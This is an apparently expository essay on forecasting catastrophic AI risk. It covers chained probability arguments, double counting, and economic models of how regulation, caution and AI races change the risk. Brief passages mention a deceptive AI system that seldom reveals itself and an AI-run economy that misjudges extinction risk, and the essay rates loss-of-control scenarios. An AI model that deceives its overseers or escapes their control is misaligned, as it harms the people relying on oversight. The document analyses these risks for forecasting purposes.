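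In an argument for catastrophe, the forecaster supposes one failure after another, so with each step pessimism about society grows more reasonable and optimism needs new support. In an argument for survival, she supposes a series of successes, so pessimism needs new support instead. In both cases, double counting makes the outcome she has divided into steps look too unlikely.

### Keeping the premises apart

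A forecaster can write down, beside each probability, what she is assuming about how people have responded so far. For premise 5 she might write that companies released dangerous systems despite the risk of lawsuits, that warnings came but were not enough, and that AI has now done more damage than Chernobyl. She can then ask what governments in that world would do next. If she can't explain why they would do better than the companies and regulators did, she should not assume they would do much better.

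Another approach is to give the response its own premise, as Nanda suggested for warning shots. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of a clear warning before any disaster. With a warning, she puts premises 4 and 5 at 45% and 15%, and without one at 85% and 65%. The averages are again 65% and 40%, which multiply to 26%. Handling the two cases separately gives

0.5 × 45% × 15% + 0.5 × 85% × 65% = 31%.

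With Carlsmith's other numbers the total risk rises from 5.1% to 6.1%.

She has to change the old premises when she adds the new one. The 65% and 40% already allow for warnings, so if she kept them and also multiplied by a 50% chance that no warning comes, she would count the warnings three times and her total would fall to 2.6%. She also has to include the cases where a warning comes and people fail anyway. Carlsmith made this point about Trump, who might have won the nomination without being an effective campaigner.

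Finally, she can estimate several steps together and compare the result with the product of the separate estimates. Carlsmith tried this in the three-premise version of his argument, where a single 20% covers everything from deployment to catastrophe. Multiplying his original premises 4, 5 and 6 gives about 25%. If he had used one belief about society repeatedly, as in the worked example, the direct estimate should have been closer to 46%. The 20% estimate is some evidence that he didn't, but he had tried to make the two versions agree and admitted that he was used to thinking in six premises.

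His other check, rewriting the argument as a series of ways to avoid catastrophe, can't detect double counting because each new probability is 100% minus the old one. A 40% probability becomes 60%, and any error remains. Soares made a related complaint that the rewritten argument still treats survival as needing only one thing to go right.

Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Double counting may not explain the whole difference, because he was also worried about the multi-stage fallacy and thought people should defer a little to the pessimists.

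When the direct estimate is higher than the product, a forecaster should look for a shared cause that she left out of the separate steps. If she can't find one, the direct estimate may be too high. As Carlsmith warned, an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to happen, and the forecaster may have overlooked a step where people could easily have stopped the disaster.

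## Putting regulation and caution into a quantitative forecast

Because a chain of premises has no dates, it can include the chance that governments will act before a disaster, but not how much it would help if they acted two years sooner. To estimate that, a forecaster needs a response model, a set of rules for how people react to the danger and how their reactions change it. Economists call such a response endogenous because the risk being forecast causes it.

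### The five parts of a response model

The model starts from the actual risk, the chance of catastrophe in each year if nobody does anything new. People with the power to act see only a perceived risk, which may be higher or lower. When the perceived risk gets high enough, they act, for example by passing a law or imposing a pause. After a delay, the action changes the actual risk by some amount.

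Suppose the risk of catastrophe in five successive years is 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in all five years is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.84, or 72%, so the total risk is 28%. Adding the five figures gives 31%, which is slightly too high because a catastrophe can happen only once. Each figure must assume that society makes no added effort to reduce the risk, or the model would count the response twice.

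Now suppose that officials act once they believe the yearly risk has reached 2%, and that their action halves the actual risk from then on.

| What officials believe | Delay | Response takes effect | Five-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true risk | 1 year | Year three | 16% |
| Half the true risk | 1 year | Year four | 18% |
| Half the true risk | 2 years | Year five | 21% |
| A quarter of the true risk | 2 years | After year five | 28% |

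Because the risk doubles every year, underestimating it by half has the same effect as responding a year late. Each further year of delay adds about twice as much risk as the one before. A response that began in year five would have to cut that year's risk from 16% to 2% to do as well as one that halved the risk from year three onward.

The effect of a response also depends on how the risk is spread over time. If the same 28% were spread evenly, at about 6.4% a year, halving the annual risk from year three would reduce the total to 20%, and halving it from year five would reduce it to 26%. A late response reduces the total more in the first example because most of the risk comes at the end. A forecaster who assumes that risk rises steeply therefore also assumes that people have time to prepare.

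### Responses that raise the risk

Societal response can also increase the risk. If an alarming incident convinces governments that they must get powerful AI before their rivals do, the yearly risk might rise by half from year three onward, to 6%, 12% and 24%, which would bring the five-year total to 39%.

Regulation can increase the total risk if it causes developers to move abroad. Suppose a law halves the risk from every developer that stays in the country, but developers responsible for a quarter of the risk leave for places where looser rules make them three times as dangerous as before. The new risk is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 3, or 1.125 times the old one, and the five-year total rises to 31%. The law would still reduce the risk if the developers that left became less than 2.5 times as dangerous.

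A forecaster who allows only for helpful responses will therefore be too optimistic, even if she has judged the chance of a response correctly.

### How much safety people would choose to buy

Several economists have built models in which society's response follows from people's preferences. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) describes a planner who decides for everyone how much consumption to give up for safety. Aschenbrenner, who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, wrote the first version alone in 2020.

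In their model, better technology lets people consume more but also makes the world more dangerous. In their main simulation, the yearly risk is proportional to the level of technology multiplied by the square of the share of possible consumption that people take. If technology doubles, people can keep the risk constant by giving up 29% of what they could consume, and still consume 41% more than before.

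At first the planner gives up no consumption for safety, because people are poor and another dollar is worth a lot to them. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less and staying alive matters more, so the planner gives up more and more consumption for safety. The yearly risk rises and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found it in models of pollution.

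Economists use a number called gamma to measure how fast extra consumption loses its value. When gamma is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. When it is higher, each doubling adds less than the last, and well-being has an upper limit. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if gamma is above 1. They set gamma at 1.5 and today's existential risk at about 0.1% a year. The risk then starts to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%.

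They also conclude that faster growth usually makes people safer. Jumping ten years ahead would raise the 65% by about 0.7 percentage points by shortening the time spent in the dangerous middle period. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) found that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

This is a simplified response model, in which the planner sees the true risk and acts without delay. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a bad enough policy could overturn their result. In one example, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule whatever happens to technology, and speeding up technology reduces the chance of survival to zero. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about the 2020 version, quoted a similar objection from the researcher Carl Shulman that the model treats policy as a single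 decision by the whole world. Countries that can benefit from one another's caution will spend less on safety than the planner would.

Thorstad had a different objection to the 2020 version, according to an online *Summary* of one of his papers. In that version, consumption drove the risk, but he thought technology was a more plausible source of the worst dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since made technology the source, and they believe their current model addresses his objection.

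The timescale is a bigger problem for applying the model to AI. Before the planner responds, the simulated risk grows by 2% a year, doubling in about 35 years. Once people are buying a lot of safety, the formula implies that the risk falls by only about 0.4% a year in the long run. If AI made the risk double every year, as in the five-year example, people would not get richer fast enough for their extra spending on safety to save them, unless AI also made them richer extraordinarily fast.

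In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks when people should switch off AI if it raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a fixed chance of extinction each year it runs. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption, so a 1% risk of extinction is equivalent to losing about 6% of consumption. By Jones's rule, people should accept that risk for 10% growth, but they should switch AI off at once if the risk is 2%, which is equivalent to losing about 12%.

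| | Extinction risk of 1% a year | Extinction risk of 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma = 1 | Run AI for 40 years; consumption rises 55-fold; 33% chance of extinction | Stop immediately |
| Gamma = 2 | Run AI for 4.5 years; consumption rises 57%; 4% chance of extinction | Stop immediately |
| Gamma = 3 | Run AI for 2.4 years; consumption rises 27%; 2% chance of extinction | Stop immediately |

Use stops after a limited number of years because life becomes more valuable as people get richer, until the gamble is no longer worthwhile. When gamma is 1, this happens after consumption has increased 55-fold.

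Jones calls his two risk levels "completely made up", but the table shows how much the outcome can depend on perceived risk. If people with a gamma of 1 believed the yearly risk was 1% when it was 2%, they would run AI for 40 years and face a 55% chance of extinction, although they would have stopped immediately had they known the true risk. With a gamma of 2, the same mistake would give them a 9% chance of extinction.

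People also differ in how much risk they would accept. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from higher consumption, so they should be more willing than rich people to take the risk. He also finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI extends life, because the benefit and the potential loss are then both years of life. A campaign that emphasizes cures for disease could therefore weaken the public's response to a warning even if it didn't change anyone's estimate of the danger.

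Neither paper lets the planner's AI influence the decision. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an economy run by AI. If people fixed the AI's aims before anyone realized that economic growth was raising the risk of extinction, the AI might underestimate the danger and never take measures against it.

### Adopting slowly while learning

Jones's planner knows the risk from the start. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suppose instead that nobody knows whether a new technology will be disastrous, and that people learn by waiting. Each sector of the economy can adopt the technology separately, but some may be unable to give it up if a disaster comes. For example, they suggest that schools might not be able to stop using chatbots even after learning that the chatbots harm students.

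In this model, each year without signs of disaster lowers the probability that the technology is disastrous. Suppose that probability starts at 50%, and that a disastrous technology would have a 10% chance of revealing itself each year. After ten years without such signs, the probability falls to about 26%, and after twenty to about 11%. The best policy is to adopt the technology in the least dangerous sectors first and in others as confidence grows, speeding up only once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

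Acemoglu and Lensman also found that people should adopt a more powerful technology more slowly if its potential harm is large and grows with its abilities. Faster improvement makes a disaster worse, and it means a short delay sacrifices less because most of the benefits lie in the future. Companies would adopt too fast because they bear only part of the harm. A different tax for each sector could correct this. If the government can't set separate taxes, it can help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

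This result supports regulation, but quiet years are reassuring only to the extent that a dangerous system would probably have revealed itself by then. If a deceptive system had only a 1% chance each year of revealing itself, ten quiet years would reduce the 50% only to 47%. The disaster in the model is also survivable. Afterward, people switch back to the old technology wherever they can, and those who cannot switch suffer the harm. Because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society can still correct course after the failure, their model is a better guide to premise 4 than to the last stage of premise 5.

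### Why a bigger disaster might not slow a race

All these planners respond to danger by becoming more cautious. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that rivals may not. He imagines two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any mental task a person can. The first to deploy it wins everything if the AI is safe, and both suffer equally if it is not.

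Suppose the prize is worth 100, deploying costs 10, and there is a 50% chance that the system is safe. The country that deploys first expects to gain 50 from the prize, pays 10, and faces a 50% chance of catastrophe. The country that waits gains nothing but faces the same chance of catastrophe, because its rival deploys.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each country | Deploy first | Wait while the rival deploys | Advantage of deploying first |
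|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −10 | −50 | 40 |
| 1,000 | −460 | −500 | 40 |
| 10,000 | −4,960 | −5,000 | 40 |

Both countries suffer the catastrophe whichever one deploys, so its harm cancels out when either compares deploying with waiting. Each would rather deploy first, though both would be better off if neither deployed. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a country that holds back can avoid the war, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

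If a warning shot convinced both countries that a catastrophe would be ten times as bad, the advantage would therefore still be 40. Tan concludes that warnings will not slow the race unless they lead governments to change what each side stands to gain or lose.

The result depends on the assumption that the rival deploys whatever the first country does. If waiting had some chance of persuading the rival to wait too, so that neither lost anything, the cost of the catastrophe would matter again. With a cost of 100, each country should wait only if it thinks that chance is above 80%. With a cost of 1,000 the threshold falls to 8%, and with a cost of 10,000 to 0.8%. A frightening warning could then make a great difference, because each country would need much less trust in the other before waiting.

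Tan discusses a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) that makes this more hopeful assumption. In it, mutual restraint can last if the harm from a catastrophe would exceed the gain from going first. Tan says the two accounts differ because the RAND paper describes the choice before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way. The forecaster therefore has to judge whether AI developers see their rivals' next move as settled. The pauses of 2026 are some evidence that they don't always, though these were short and may have had more to do with lawsuits and security than with trust.

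Even in Tan's model, a warning can matter if it changes the countries' estimate of the chance that the system is safe. If they put that chance at 50%, deploying first is better by 40. If a warning persuaded both that it was 5%, the expected prize would be 5 and the cost 10, so both would prefer to be second. His claim that warnings fail therefore applies much less to warnings that a particular system will probably cause a catastrophe than to warnings about how bad a catastrophe would be.

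A warning can also speed up the race. Suppose a country thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, the country sees an additional advantage of 200 in deploying first, because it would replace a more dangerous system with a safer one. If a warning doubles the estimated loss, this advantage, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", doubles to 400. He also cites Growiec and Prettner (2025), who found that people who expect extinction become more impatient and invest less in preventing it.

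Tan proposes two changes to the payoffs. Developers could be required to deposit money before deploying and lose it if the system is unsafe. In the example, a deposit of 80 would cancel the advantage of going first. Tan calculates that to match the choice of a planner who counted both countries' losses, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, which he admits nobody could pay. Alternatively, the winner could promise to share the prize. If the loser received 40% of it, neither country would gain by going first.

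Monitoring alone can let the leading country slow down when it sees that its rival is far behind. But near the end of the race, a country that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan therefore wants monitoring and prize-sharing together.

The model has only two players, both equally exposed, and a prize that goes entirely to the winner. So far, followers have caught up with leading AI models within months, which doesn't fit a winner-takes-all race, although Tan could reply that the prize for general intelligence would be different. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach less uniform results for competing firms. In their model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up the technology's arrival, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on which side of a cutoff the firms are on. Regulation can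 help in some of these cases.

### Choosing the strength of the response

These models show which way a response might go, but a forecaster still needs numbers for her own model. She can look for them in three places.

Past regulation is most useful for forecasting delays. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act a year after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, but the law let shipping companies phase out single-hull tankers over 25 years. A forecaster who counted only the year it took to pass the law would greatly underestimate the delay. The effects of regulation are harder to estimate, because researchers usually measure how a rule changed an industry's activity rather than its worst dangers. The economists Galasso and Luo found that patents on medical implants fell by about a third when a wider group of companies faced possible liability for the implants. That suggests liability can slow a technology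 considerably, but the missing patents might have covered safer implants.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a direct estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen safety spending over ten years would reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85%. This would cut the risk by about 5% for less than a thousandth of the world's consumption. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main simulation, the same share of consumption would cut the risk by only about 0.1%. Both figures are guesses, and the gap between them shows how little anyone knows about this part of the model.

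**Forecasts conditional on an incident.** A forecaster can estimate the chance of a response with and without a certain incident. Suppose she gives a binding international agreement a 60% chance after an AI failure that kills 100 people and a 20% chance without one, and gives such a failure a 40% chance. Her overall chance of an agreement should then be 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20%, or 36%. If she had separately estimated that overall chance at 50%, at least one of her four numbers would be wrong.

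The 60% and the 20% reflect more than the incident's effect, because a world that has such a failure probably also has more dangerous AI and more worried officials. The question also has to specify the incident precisely, since 100 deaths at a hospital might provoke quite a different reaction from 100 deaths at a military base.

Some AI companies have published if-then commitments to put certain safeguards in place or stop if a model reaches a certain dangerous ability. The companies can usually rewrite these commitments, which makes them less useful for a forecast than they seem, even though they specify both a trigger and an action.

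Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, pledging to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. A rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Suppose a forecaster had given the old pledge an 80% chance of being kept. Under the new policy, Anthropic would pause only if it also had a significant lead at the time. If she gives that a 30% chance, the chance of a pause falls to 24%. She should also allow for the policy being rewritten again. If a voluntary pledge has a 20% chance of being weakened each year, it has only a 51% chance of lasting three years without being weakened.

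Companies can also do more than they promised. Anthropic halted some of its riskier training later that year, and OpenAI stopped more of its own without having promised to. So a written pledge is best treated as one piece of evidence about a company's intentions.

The new condition in Anthropic's policy fits Tan's account, in which it is too risky for anyone to stop while a rival is close behind. A promise to pause if rivals did might have eased this problem by giving them a reason to think that their own restraint would be matched. By the calculation above, even a small chance of that can be enough to justify restraint when the danger is great.

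### When measured relations stop holding

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticized how governments used statistics to choose policies. His point, now called the Lucas critique, was that relations measured under one policy may fail under another, because people change their behavior in response. For example, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could create jobs by letting prices rise faster. But when governments tried this, workers and companies came to expect higher prices and set wages accordingly, so the jobs did not last. The old relation had held only while people did not expect the policy.

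The same thing could happen with AI incidents. Suppose companies voluntarily disclose half of their serious incidents, so a forecaster who sees 10 reports correctly infers that there were 20. The government then introduces a fine for each incident, and companies start disclosing only a quarter. The next year there are again 20 incidents, but only 5 reports. Using the old ratio, the forecaster infers 10 incidents and concludes that the fine has halved the danger. Officials who make the same mistake may relax their rules and so increase the actual risk.

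The events of 2026 could mislead in the same way. Companies paused after incidents when no rule required it, and their rivals could not count on them to do so. If a law required a long shutdown after every serious alert, companies might take more care to avoid alerts, or they might make their monitoring less sensitive. The average pause in 2026 is not good evidence about either response.

One answer to Lucas is to build a model from people's goals, as these economists did. If the countries in Tan's model want to win and to survive, he can work out what they would do under a liability rule that nobody has tried. But the modeler still has to put numbers on those goals, and the numbers come from other settings. Economists estimate gamma partly from how people save and invest, and nobody has observed a society weighing higher consumption against a chance of extinction. A forecaster can at least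 ask whether a new rule would give anyone a reason to hide, move or hurry, and if so, rely less on past figures.

### Separate branches or a single average

A forecaster who models how society will respond to AI can publish a single risk estimate averaged across the possible responses, or describe several responses and give the risk under each. Barnett and Scher take the second approach, describing four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rating the dangers of each in words.

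| Response | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build an Off Switch and eventually halt the most advanced work | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The American government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with little government involvement | High | High | Medium | Medium |
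| Countries slow one another down by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher favor a halt, and a reader who trusts AI companies more than they do might change several of the ratings. But in the table, they rate the risk of losing control as high both when the government does almost nothing and when it takes over AI development, which is a very strong response. A scale from weak to strong regulation would hide this similarity.

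In the five-year example, suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to a response that halves the risk from year three, a 25% chance to no response, and a 15% chance to a race that raises the risk by half. Her all-things-considered estimate is the weighted average, 0.6 × 16% + 0.25 × 28% + 0.15 × 39%, or about 22%.

The average can mislead an official who could influence the response, because it doesn't show that the risk is 16% with a helpful law and 39% with a race. The average is also hard to update. If year three ends without the helpful law, only the other two branches are left, and the risk for the remaining two years alone is about 27%. Somebody who knew only the 22% could not work this out, and might even lower it because three of the five years had passed safely.

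Branches mislead in other ways. Readers tend to give several listed possibilities similar weight. Someone who treated the three branches as equally likely would get 28%, the same as if nobody responded at all. A detailed story about an arms race can also feel more likely than it is, because each added detail makes it easier to imagine but less probable. The list may also be incomplete. Barnett and Scher's diagram of how their four responses could lead to one another assumes that the world avoids catastrophe at each step. They say they left out the many ways it could fail, so a reader who looked only at the diagram might think that every path ends safely.

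Attaching a probability and a date to each branch reduces these problems and lets people check part of the forecast early. One five-year period can't show whether 22% was a good estimate. But a forecaster who gave a 60% chance to a law taking effect by year three, and made similar forecasts for a few dozen other laws and agreements, would soon find out whether she expects too much or too little of governments.
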